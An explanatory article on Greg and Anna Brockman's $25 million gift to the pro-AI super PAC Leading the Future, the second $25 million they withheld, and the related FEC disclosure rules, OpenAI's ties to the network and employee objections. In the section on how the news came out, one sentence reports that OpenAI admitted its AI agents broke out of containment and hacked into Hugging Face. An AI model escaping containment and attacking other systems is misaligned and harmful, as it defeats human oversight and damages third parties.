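# Greg Brockman's withheld $25 million for the super PAC Leading the Future

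## Super PACs, pledges and the groups spending on AI policy

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. In September 2025 he and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future (LTF), a network of political committees that works to elect members of Congress who favour light, national rules for artificial intelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the Brockmans later withheld a second $25 million.

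The gift is part of a much larger flow of money. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, AI developers and a handful of executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that keep their donors private, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The center is an advocacy group that wants to end unlimited election spending. Tracing any one donor's share requires knowing what US law lets these groups do, what they must disclose, and when.

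### What a super PAC may do

An ordinary political action committee (PAC) collects money and gives it to candidates, and federal law caps both steps. In the 2025–2026 cycle, an individual may give such a committee $5,000 a year, and the committee may give a candidate $3,500 or $5,000 per election, depending on the committee's status. Because a super PAC gives nothing to candidates, it may accept contributions of any size. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, formally calls a super PAC an "independent-expenditure-only political committee".

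Super PACs date from 2010. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that preventing corruption does not justify capping independent expenditures, meaning election spending not coordinated with a campaign. A federal appeals court then considered donations from individuals to a group called SpeechNow. According to the FEC's summary, the court reasoned that because independent expenditures cannot corrupt, neither can the donations that fund them, so capping those donations violates the First Amendment. A few months later, the FEC's *AO 2010-11* (2010), an advisory opinion, allowed committees that make only independent expenditures to accept unlimited sums from corporations and labour unions too.

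A super PAC may not accept funds from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations, according to the FEC's *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 2* (2026), a training text for committee treasurers. It also may not give to candidates, party committees, or PACs that give to candidates and parties, as Political Law Briefing notes.

A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on independent expenditures, which must meet two conditions under the FEC's definition. First, the message must expressly advocate the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, either with explicit words such as "re-elect" or "reject" or in terms that a reasonable person could only read as encouragement to elect or defeat someone. Second, the sponsor must not have made it in cooperation with the candidate, the campaign, a party or their agents, or at their suggestion. A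 coordinated advertisement counts as an in-kind contribution, a gift of goods or services to the candidate, which super PACs may not make. The FEC finds coordination only when a communication meets all three parts of its test. Campaign Legal Center considers the separation between super PACs and candidates too weak in practice and wants stronger enforcement.

### Pledges, contributions and the reporting calendar

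A pledge is an announced intention to give, while a contribution is money that a committee has received and reported to the FEC. The reporting form has a line for debts owed to the committee, but LTF entered zero there in its reports for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. A donor can therefore announce a large gift and never send it, without the pledge appearing in FEC records.

For the same reason, a political group can announce totals far above its receipts. When LTF went public on 26 August 2025, it said it had amassed $100 million, as Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 shows that the committee had received $25.1 million by that date. In April 2026 the network put its fundraising at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes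 shape as cash piles up* (2026), while the lead committee's two FEC reports totaled about $75.5 million. Unpaid pledges and undisclosed gifts to the network's nonprofit may each explain part of the gap, but nobody outside the network can say how much.

Quarterly filers such as LTF followed this calendar in the election year. The dates come from JD Supra's *Compliance Reminder* and the FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)* (2026).

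| Report | Period | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| April quarterly | 1 January – 31 March | 15 April 2026 |
| July quarterly | 1 April – 30 June | 15 July 2026 |
| October quarterly | 1 July – 30 September | 15 October 2026 |
| Pre-general | 1 – 14 October | 22 October 2026 |
| Post-general | 15 October – 23 November | 3 December 2026 |
| Year-end | 24 November – 31 December | 31 January 2027 |

Only committees that gave or spent money on the general election between 1 and 14 October had to file the pre-general report.

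LTF filed its first report on 30 January 2026, so the Brockmans' payments of 12 September 2025 appeared in FEC records twenty weeks after the committee received them.

Committees disclose their spending much sooner than their donors. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, until the 20th day before an election, a committee must report within 48 hours once its independent expenditures in a contest reach $10,000. After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Spending for a candidate and spending against that candidate's opponent count towards the same total. Voters may therefore learn within two days that a committee has bought advertisements in a local race, but not find out who funded them for months.

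Some groups never disclose their donors. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the US tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some political work and usually doesn't have to name its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, not the people who funded the nonprofit. Critics call this "dark money". Super PACs do have to disclose what they give to nonprofits, so LTF had to report the $500,000 it donated to its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, in October 2025.

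### Leading the Future

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, launched the network with Brockman. Moore named two staff members, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. Moffatt runs Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm. Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York governor Andrew Cuomo. He had also been a spokesman since 2023 for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and the model for this one. The launch plan called for federal and state super PACs, 501(c)(4) groups for issue campaigns, and scorecards grading candidates.

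Fortune (2025) reported that the network would back both Democrats and Republicans, which it does through separate committees. Think Big spends to support Democrats who suit the network and to oppose those who do not, while American Mission supports Republicans. Leading the Future funds both committees and reported no independent expenditures of its own in 2025 or the first quarter of 2026. It gave each one $5 million in December 2025, $5 million in February 2026 and $10 million in the second quarter, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported, for a total of $20 million each by the end of June. It also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, in March 2026.

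A third arm, Building the Future, appeared late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies need. It began running advertisements in mid-October, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online map of the network. By 1 December it had spent $2.51 million, all supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

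Build American AI is the network's 501(c)(4). It runs issue advertising and organises supporters, and it need not disclose who pays for either. Its social media advertisements have called on Congress to pass one national AI standard in place of separate state rules (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, Reuters).

The network as a whole also says it wants a single set of national rules. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Rozen that it seeks members of Congress who will advance a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and at its launch it stressed the danger that China would come to dominate the technology. Citation Needed describes the programme more critically, as an effort to head off stricter regulation with a federal law that would override tougher state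 ones. Both descriptions involve a single federal law that displaces state law, but they differ over how demanding it would be, which the phrase "national framework" leaves open.

Six large contributions make up nearly all the money that the network's federal committees have reported receiving from outside donors. Five appear in Leading the Future's two reports, and the sixth, from the Silicon Valley investor Ron Conway, went to Think Big.

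| Date received | Payer | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | A16Z Capital Management, LLC | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway | $500,000 | Think Big |
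| 11 February 2026 | A16Z Capital Management, LLC | $25 million | Leading the Future |

At the launch, Moore named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, among the backers, but neither of the two reports lists him as a donor. He may have given to a part of the network that does not disclose its donors, or he may not have given by the end of March 2026.

### Who paid Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million

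Sources disagree about who gave the largest sum in the table. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, wrote that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each "personally" gave $12.5 million in 2025. Transformer attributes the full $50 million given in 2025 and 2026 to individuals rather than the firm. Rozen credited the two men "along with" their firm. Adding up the amounts listed under every name in the filings would give $100 million rather than $50 million.

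FEC records show that the $25 million LTF listed from A16Z Capital Management, LLC and the $12.5 million it listed from each of Andreessen and Horowitz are the same money. All three entries are dated 22 August 2025. The firm's is marked "see attribution below" and the founders' are marked "partnership attribution". LTF reported $50.1 million in contributions for 2025, which is $25 million from the firm, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. If the founders had also given separately, the total would have been $75.1 million. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January to March 2026, lists another $25 million payment from the firm on 11 February, splits it between the founders in the same way, and gives total contributions for the quarter of exactly $25 million.

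The double listing follows from a rule about limited liability companies (LLCs), set out in the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*. An LLC that has not chosen to be taxed as a corporation, and has no publicly traded shares, generally counts as a partnership. A partnership's gift counts as coming from both the firm and its partners, and the firm must tell the recipient how to divide it among them. If the firm assigns the gift to only some partners, it must take the money from those partners' profits alone. For gifts to candidates, the rule stops partners from avoiding their personal limits by giving through the firm. Gifts to super PACs have no such limits, but the FEC has applied the attribution rule to them too, as Policy Soapbox reported, so people are named alongside the company.

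The firm made the payments, which total $50 million, twice what the Brockmans gave. The law attributes half of the money to each founder.

### The groups on the other side

Public First, a rival network launched some months after LTF to counter it, supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Much of its known money comes from Anthropic, OpenAI's most direct competitor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, an affiliated group that opposes federal laws to block state AI rules. Rozen calls that group a political action committee, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says Anthropic gave the money to a nonprofit on the condition that it not be spent on elections. If Sledge is right, the $40 million is not comparable to LTF's receipts, which are campaign funds.

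Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, also formed to counter LTF. It wants the government to place binding requirements on AI companies, and it defends candidates who support such requirements. Charlie Blaettler, a spokesperson for the group, told Rozen that industry leaders had set up LTF solely to oppose those candidates. Rozen's report does not name the group's individual funders. A public tracker published under the Guardrails Alliance name uses FEC filings to follow money from LTF's donors through the network's committees and into particular races.

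## What the Brockmans pledged, paid and withheld

LTF received $25 million from the Brockmans in September 2025. Stan reported that the group had said the couple would give $50 million in total, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) also attributed the $50 million figure to the super PAC. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote more firmly that the Brockmans had "committed to contributing" the money. It added that they had no history of political giving on anything like this scale.

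The public evidence for the pledge therefore comes largely from LTF, its recipient. A new political group has reasons to announce large sums, because candidates may change their positions to avoid a well-funded opponent. Still, LTF's account is plausible, because the couple paid the first half in the year LTF had named and the sum fits the launch announcement. Andreessen Horowitz went on to give $50 million, which together with $50 million from the Brockmans would equal the $100 million LTF claimed in August 2025.

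### Two gifts of $12.5 million

The first half arrived on 12 September 2025, seventeen days after the launch. Leading the Future reported a separate gift of $12.5 million from each spouse, without the attribution notes that appear beside Andreessen's and Horowitz's names. The report lists Greg Brockman as president and co-founder of OpenAI. It lists Anna Brockman's employer and occupation only as "information requested per best efforts", the usual wording when a committee has asked a donor for details and not received them.

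In 2025 the couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Donald Trump. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) credited the whole amount to Greg Brockman, while Gizmodo, citing FEC records, reported that each spouse gave $12.5 million, the same amount each gave LTF. The Brockmans therefore gave $50 million to super PACs in 2025, half of it to LTF. This total is easy to confuse with the $50 million they pledged to LTF alone, of which they paid half.

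### The payment that did not arrive

According to Stan, LTF told the New York Times in February 2026 that the Brockmans' second donation would come in the first quarter. Andreessen Horowitz made its second payment that month, but the Brockmans had not made theirs by the end of the quarter on 31 March.

This became public on 15 April, when Leading the Future filed its first-quarter report. The only contribution it listed was the firm's payment. Anyone who compared the report with LTF's February statement could have seen that the money was late, eight weeks before Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff about it.

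But a late payment is weak evidence of a change of mind. LTF had set the date publicly, and donors can miss such dates for many reasons, including taxes, the sale of shares or a wish to give closer to the election. The April filing did not show whether the gift was delayed or cancelled. The couple made no payment in the second quarter either, but LTF's report for that period was not due until 15 July, and by then Brockman had told his colleagues what the couple intended.

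### The message of 11 June

Brockman sent the message on Slack, the workplace messaging service that OpenAI uses. Stan reported that he sent it ten days after OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the super PAC. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had given employees a preview of that statement on 1 June, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

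In the three published sentences of the message, Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that LTF kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it" (Yildirim quoted this sentence, but Stan left it out). He also wrote that the couple had donated $25 million "so far" and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

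That last sentence is weaker than a refusal. Having no plans to give more is a present intention that could later change, and "so far" and "at this time" both leave room for another gift. In the published sentences, Brockman did not say that he and his wife would not give again or that they had withdrawn their pledge. He also did not mention the $50 million or the first-quarter date, or ask LTF to return what it had already received.

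The sentence about turning the ship is harder to interpret, because "it" could refer to several things. Brockman may have meant that he wanted to change LTF's direction. In that case, the unpaid $25 million would have given him some influence over the group, and the pause might have ended if LTF changed course. He may equally have meant the distraction inside OpenAI, or the way the donation reflected on the company. In either of those cases, the pause would have been a response to trouble at work, which another gift would have renewed. Three sentences are too little to decide between these readings, which bear on the couple's motives more than on the payments.

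Leading the Future had said publicly that another $25 million was on its way, but Brockman was now telling OpenAI's employees that it was not.

### Dropped, backed out or withheld

News reports described the decision in stronger terms than Brockman did. In Stan's article, the couple "pulled out" of the second donation. One headline said Brockman "drops" the donation, and another said he "backs out" of it. According to Yildirim's headline, he pulled his support from the group altogether.

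"Withheld" fits the evidence best, because LTF publicly expected a payment by a certain date, the donors did not make it, and they left open whether they ever would. However, the word can suggest that the money was owed. "Pulled support" goes too far, since LTF kept the first $25 million and continued to fund its affiliates. "Dropped" suggests a final decision, which the message does not express. "Backed out" is closer, but it implies that the Brockmans had personally given their word, and the firmest statements about the size and timing of the pledge came from LTF.

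The pledge was probably not legally enforceable. US courts generally do not enforce a bare promise to make a gift, because a contract requires each side to give something in exchange. The main exception is promissory estoppel, which allows a court to enforce a promise if the other party reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. Some courts also enforce pledges to charities more readily than other promised gifts, but a super PAC is not a charity. To use the exception, Leading the Future (LTF) would have had to show that the Brockmans themselves made a definite promise and that it committed money in reliance on that promise. LTF did not list the pledge as a debt in its first two reports, which suggests that it did not treat the second $25 million as money it could collect, though this does not settle the legal question.

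As time has passed, withholding the money has also come closer to dropping the pledge. LTF raised its money to influence the midterms of 3 November 2026, and a gift that arrives afterwards cannot pay for advertising in them. A payment after the election but before 31 December would still meet the schedule that LTF described, of $25 million in each year.

### How the news came out

Brockman never announced the change publicly. Theodore Schleifer and Mike Isaac reported it in the New York Times on Wednesday 30 September 2026, after obtaining the Slack message. A representative for the Brockmans and LTF both declined to comment to the newspaper, as Stan noted. Maxwell Zeff and Laura J. Nelson covered the story for the Wall Street Journal, adding that Brockman had said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. On 2 October Lovely published an article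 in Semafor based on a wider set of internal Slack messages, which showed how employees had pressed Brockman over the donation.

Most of the coverage appeared in the first days of October, about a month before the election, which can give the impression that Brockman abandoned LTF late in the campaign. Present-tense headlines added to that impression, as did later stories about the network's decline, such as Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026), published on 31 October, three days before the vote.

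The decision was already almost four months old when the Times reported it. Brockman had told staff in writing by 11 June, when the couple were ten weeks past the first-quarter date. If LTF's February statement reflected what the Brockmans had told it, they changed course between February and 11 June, but the decision could be older if the group was only stating its own hopes.

Brockman wrote his message in June, so the later events that Yildirim mentioned alongside the news cannot explain it. In July, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken out of containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, employees donated more than $200,000 to a super PAC opposed to LTF. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers urged party leaders to reject the network's money. These events may still have given the couple reasons not to reconsider.

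### Whether either spouse gave later

The message's wording did not rule out a later gift, and LTF had more than four months of campaigning ahead. No such gift has appeared in FEC data.

| Period | Gifts to LTF from either spouse | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August – December 2025 | $25 million, on 12 September | Leading the Future |
| January – March 2026 | None | Leading the Future |
| April – June 2026 | None | Stan |
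| July – September 2026 | None | Hashim and Irwin |
| From October 2026 | None listed by early December | Citation Needed |

The third quarter is the most informative period because it began after the message and ended on the day the Times published its story. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), written the day after the October filing deadline, says that LTF reported no new donations from anyone in those three months.

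The evidence is less complete for the final weeks of the campaign. In early December, around the time the post-general reports were due, Citation Needed's map of the network still listed the gifts of 12 September 2025 as the Brockmans' only ones. It also still put LTF's receipts at $75.1 million, the total the committee had reached by the end of March. The map does not give a closing date for its donor data, so the Brockmans may have made a gift in October or November that was not yet listed.

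The couple also did not fund LTF's two older affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, separately in 2025. Apart from transfers from LTF, Think Big received only Ron Conway's gift that year. NOTUS reported that American Mission received $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, so at least some of Joe Lonsdale's backing went to that group.

The source of funding for Building the Future, the network's newest committee, is less certain. According to Transformer, the committee reported no receipts up to 30 September. Hashim and Irwin inferred from its first $400,000 of spending that it must have raised money after that date. LTF is an obvious possible source, and the committee's later reports should identify its donors.

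FEC records show only that the Brockmans' disclosed giving to LTF stopped at $25 million. A gift to an LTF committee after 23 November would not appear until the year-end reports, and a gift to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, might never become public. Nothing indicates that the Brockmans made either kind of gift, and a secret gift to the network would be hard to reconcile with what Greg Brockman told his colleagues in June.

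## Whether the donation was personal or OpenAI's

OpenAI had already said publicly that LTF did not speak for it when Brockman told colleagues that the group kept reflecting on the company. Both statements could be true, because a company and a political group can be linked in several ways, and people easily mistake one for another.

| Kind of link | What it involves | Where evidence would appear |
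|---|---|---|
| A company's contribution | The company decides to give and pays from its own funds | FEC reports, if the recipient is a super PAC; often nowhere, if it is a 501(c)(4) |
| An executive's contribution | Someone who helps run the company gives private money | FEC reports, under that person's name |
| Advice from company staff | Employees help to plan or guide the group | Usually only press reports and leaked messages |
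| A claim of company backing | The group or its staff tell others that the company supports it | The group's publicity and its staff's remarks |

The Brockmans' $25 million was an executive's contribution, and no public record shows that OpenAI itself gave money to Leading the Future. However, OpenAI's policy chief advised on the group's creation, and an official in the network later described OpenAI as one of its funders.

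LTF's filing named OpenAI only as Greg Brockman's employer. Federal rules require committees to ask for the employer and occupation of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year, so the entry is not evidence that the company paid. Federal law also bans contributions in someone else's name, so OpenAI could not lawfully have reimbursed the couple, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. Brockman may owe much of his wealth to OpenAI, but the money he earned there is his own.

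### OpenAI's stated position

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action. The same day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI would not make similar donations, according to Gold's CNN report *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. Employees could still support whomever they liked. Lehane told CNN that OpenAI did not give to political action committees or 501(c)(4)s because it wanted to keep control of its political spending.

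This objection is to a method of spending, and it would apply equally to a group whose aims OpenAI shared. A super PAC's managers decide how to use its donors' money, whereas a company that lobbies directly chooses its own message. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from just under $1.8 million in 2024 to nearly $3 million in 2025, and was a record $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a watchdog's profile of Lehane.

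The company made more detailed claims on 1 June in OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the post that Kwon had previewed to staff:

- On donations, OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It promised to be transparent if its approach changed.
- On direction, it wrote that it "does not direct the activities of LTF".
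- On visibility, it denied having any "into their operations".
- On representation, it wrote: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

OpenAI also said that employees who donate to or advise political organisations speak only for themselves. It called the Brockmans' support for LTF personal, but acknowledged that such activity "can raise questions about what OpenAI believes".

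These claims cover less than they seem to. The list of donations omits 501(c)(4)s, which Lehane had included in February, although OpenAI's spokespeople have separately denied that the company funded Build American AI. The claims about direction and visibility are in the present tense, so they do not cover the months when LTF's founders were planning it. OpenAI's general remark about employees who advise political groups would apply to Lehane, but the company did not mention his part in creating LTF.

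The claim about visibility is the most awkward, because OpenAI's president was one of LTF's largest donors. Brockman said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, so he was at least following what it did. But LTF's affiliates must publicly report their election spending within days, so his remark does not show that he had inside information, let alone that he shared any with the company.

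### Brockman's position at OpenAI

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, rejected any separation between OpenAI and the super PAC. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, argued that they were "two sides of the same coin" because OpenAI's political strategist had conceived the super PAC and OpenAI's president had funded and launched it.

Brockman himself has connected his giving to his work. In late December 2025 he wrote on X that he and his wife had begun making political contributions, and that the country must work closely with "builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" on AI (Business Insider, 2026). In February he told WIRED that the donations served OpenAI's founding mission, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

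LTF also gained from its association with OpenAI. At its launch, LTF claimed to represent "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators", according to the press release quoted in *The crypto playbook doesn't work for AI* (Piper, 2026). But Perplexity, which gave $100,000, was the only AI company among the donors in LTF's first two reports. LTF's claim would have looked weak without the link to OpenAI that Brockman's job title provided.

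Some people in Washington appear to have taken LTF for OpenAI's representative. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, wrote that in his experience congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what LTF wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it. Theodore Schleifer of the New York Times has explained that such confusion can suit a company, which can disown an executive's personal donation when it is embarrassing and take credit for it when it is useful. Obsolete quoted both men.

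Brockman replied on 28 May that the money came from him and his wife personally, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Other OpenAI leaders' donations support the idea that executives there act separately. In 2025, chief executive Sam Altman gave $7,000 to a fund for the Democratic senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia, while chief operating officer Brad Lightcap gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman's campaign. If every executive's gift represented OpenAI, the company would have been supporting both parties.

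The comparison is limited because the Brockmans gave LTF more than 3,500 times what Altman gave Warner's fund, and LTF is devoted to OpenAI's own industry. Employees can spend their own money on causes that benefit their employer, so Brockman's belief that the gift helped OpenAI's mission does not make it OpenAI's gift. But that belief does weaken any suggestion that the donation was unrelated to his job.

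### Lehane's part in creating the group

The best evidence of a link between OpenAI and the super PAC, beyond the money, concerns Lehane, who ran the company's political work. According to a Wall Street Journal passage that Obsolete reproduced, he and Brockman, both senior OpenAI executives, took part in initial conversations in 2025 about the need to shape policies friendly to the industry. Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, also took part.

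Lehane, a longtime Democratic operative, helped set up Fairshake, the model for LTF, before he took charge of OpenAI's policy team in August 2024. Lapowsky wrote in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that LTF's founders created it with Lehane's input. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, from June 2026, reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had also picked Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's former spokesman, to help lead LTF. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when Transformer asked, but that does not confirm the claim, which rests on what unnamed people believed.

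An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that LTF's organisers had consulted Lehane while setting it up but that he had no current involvement. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way" and had given LTF no feedback since its launch. He also distanced OpenAI from the group's methods, telling another publication that the company wasn't "so much into the tactics".

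One report conflicts with Lehane's claim that his role ended at the launch. As Lapowsky noted, The Information wrote that he "provides informal advice" to the super PAC, and the present tense implies a continuing role. Informal advice can mean anything from a regular strategy call to an occasional chat with Vlasto, a former colleague. The report gives no dates or examples, so it raises doubt about Lehane's account but does not refute it.

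Critics have often claimed more than this evidence supports. The Tech Oversight Project called LTF Lehane's "brainchild", though the Journal described a conversation among several people. Revolving Door Project wrote that setting up LTF was one of Lehane's first acts at OpenAI, but the group launched a year after he took over the policy team. Revolving Door Project also argued that the Journal's report seemed to contradict OpenAI's statement of 1 June. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can help plan a group one year and not direct it the next. The better criticism is that OpenAI answered questions about LTF with this statement and left out the fact most relevant to them.

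It is harder to tell whether Lehane acted for OpenAI or for himself. His job was to plan OpenAI's political strategy, and the conversations were about AI policy, so his work and his private activity would have been very hard to separate. OpenAI has said that employees may advise political groups in a personal capacity, but that distinction makes more sense for an engineer who volunteers on a campaign.

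The distinction also matters legally because, under federal rules, an employer that pays someone to provide services to a political committee generally makes an in-kind contribution, unless the employee does the work in free time or makes up the hours. A super PAC may accept such help from a company but must report it. LTF reported nothing from OpenAI in its first two filings, which fits Lehane's description of a minor, early role. Conversations before the committee existed may not have counted as services to it.

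### Who funds Build American AI

The most direct claim that OpenAI paid came from Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, a group in LTF's network. On 3 May 2026 he told Transformer by text message that four separate entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Zac Moffatt and Vlasto, who run LTF, which funds his organisation.

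Both organisations contradicted him. Jesse Hunt, LTF's spokesperson, said that neither LTF nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions on candidates, policy and operations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. That denial of involvement seems to conflict with Transformer's report that Lehane was among those who advised on creating both the nonprofit and the super PAC.

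Leamer's messages deserve some weight because an executive director ought to know who pays for the work. But he wrote that the funders dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto rather than him, so his knowledge of the funders may have been second-hand. The simplest explanation is that he used OpenAI's name as shorthand for Brockman. If so, Leamer made the same mistake that Kasten described in congressional offices, even though Leamer worked for the network.

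Money from the Brockmans could also have reached the nonprofit through LTF. A month after the couple's gift, LTF donated $500,000 to Build American AI. The gift made up about half of LTF's receipts for 2025. The denial that the Brockmans "donated to" Build American AI is consistent with this, since a donor to LTF does not choose where LTF sends its money.

A direct, secret donation from OpenAI would also fit Leamer's words. No document supports this, and it would make both organisations' denials false, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the nonprofit, Build American AI, keeps its donors private. In 2025, LTF and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for a national law overriding state AI rules. LTF's donation would have covered only a small part of that amount, so unless LTF paid for most of the campaign itself, the nonprofit had other donors whom it has not named.

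As for whether OpenAI had "a say", Transformer pointed out that the network's positions had moved in the same direction as the company's. Build American AI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315, shortly after OpenAI did. LTF endorsed New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, after spending millions against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored it. This could reflect OpenAI's influence, but both endorsements came after the Illinois legislature had passed its bill and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act in December, and groups often accept laws they failed to stop. Build American AI also objected in May to mandatory outside audits of advanced models, and the network kept spending on candidates who opposed strict regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, LTF's largest donor, had long opposed state AI laws.

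### The couple's gift to MAGA Inc.

The Brockmans' other $25 million gift, to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc., helps to separate the effect of Brockman's position from the effect of Lehane's advice. The couple made it in the same month as their gift to LTF. It was nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised in six months, according to techyes' *Openai president greg brockman trump super pac*. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) noted that it also made them the largest donor in the group's year-end report, by about $5 million.

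OpenAI told Lapowsky that Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. was also personal. This is easier to accept than the same explanation for the Leading the Future gift, because MAGA Inc. exists to support a politician rather than to shape AI policy, and there are no comparable reports of Lehane helping to create it or of its staff calling OpenAI a funder. The gift may still have helped OpenAI, which wants good relations with the White House, but that does not show that the company made or arranged it.

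Some people blamed OpenAI for the gift, although the company had no known part in it. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT cited the Brockmans' donations, along with OpenAI's contracts with the Defense Department and the immigration agency ICE. By June its organisers claimed that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, though OpenAI has not published how many did.

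### Anthropic's corporate donations

Anthropic, by contrast, gave to Public First Action in its own name. In its announcement of 12 February, Anthropic (2026) listed the policies it wanted the group to promote, including transparency rules for AI developers and opposition to overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so the public learned of the gift because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

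The February announcement did not mention any ban on using the money in elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the gift as support for candidates. This was a natural reading because Public First Action had ties to two super PACs, one for each party, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). A week later, the group's Democratic arm spent $450,000 to help Bores, which Bloomberg Government reported under the headline *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

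Anthropic (2026) made the limits public on 21 July, when it announced another $20 million donation. It wrote that both donations were solely for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", which confirms Sledge's account of the conditions. If the conditions applied from the start, as Anthropic's wording implies, its money did not pay for the advertisements supporting Bores. No one has disclosed a similar restriction on the Brockmans' money, which went to a committee whose purpose was to influence elections.

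But a restricted gift can still help a group to campaign. If Anthropic pays for public education that Public First Action would otherwise have funded itself, the group can spend more of its other donations on elections. On 30 June, before Anthropic's second gift, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's first $20 million was at most a quarter of that, so the group had plenty of other money. The restriction limits how the group can use Anthropic's money, but its effect on total election spending depends on how much the group would have spent on education without that money.

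## How OpenAI employees objected

In June 2026, after months of complaints about Leading the Future (LTF), OpenAI employees warned their managers that researchers who disliked their leaders' politics could look for work at Anthropic, a competitor whose political spending supported the other side. Much of the public evidence comes from internal Slack messages that Lovely described in Semafor.

### Complaints from February to May

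Employees were complaining about the super PAC by February 2026, according to Lovely. The Brockmans' gift had just become public in LTF's first report, filed on 30 January. Chris Lehane then told staff in a 12 February memo that OpenAI itself would not fund such groups. He later told WIRED, in remarks that Obsolete reproduced, that the company had repeatedly tried to make this clear, including in internal posts for employees.

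These assurances were about who had paid, but employees also objected to what the money was for. According to Stan's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, they criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation. A statement about the company's own spending could not answer that criticism, because a company's president can use private money to influence regulation. LTF denies that it wants to prevent all regulation.

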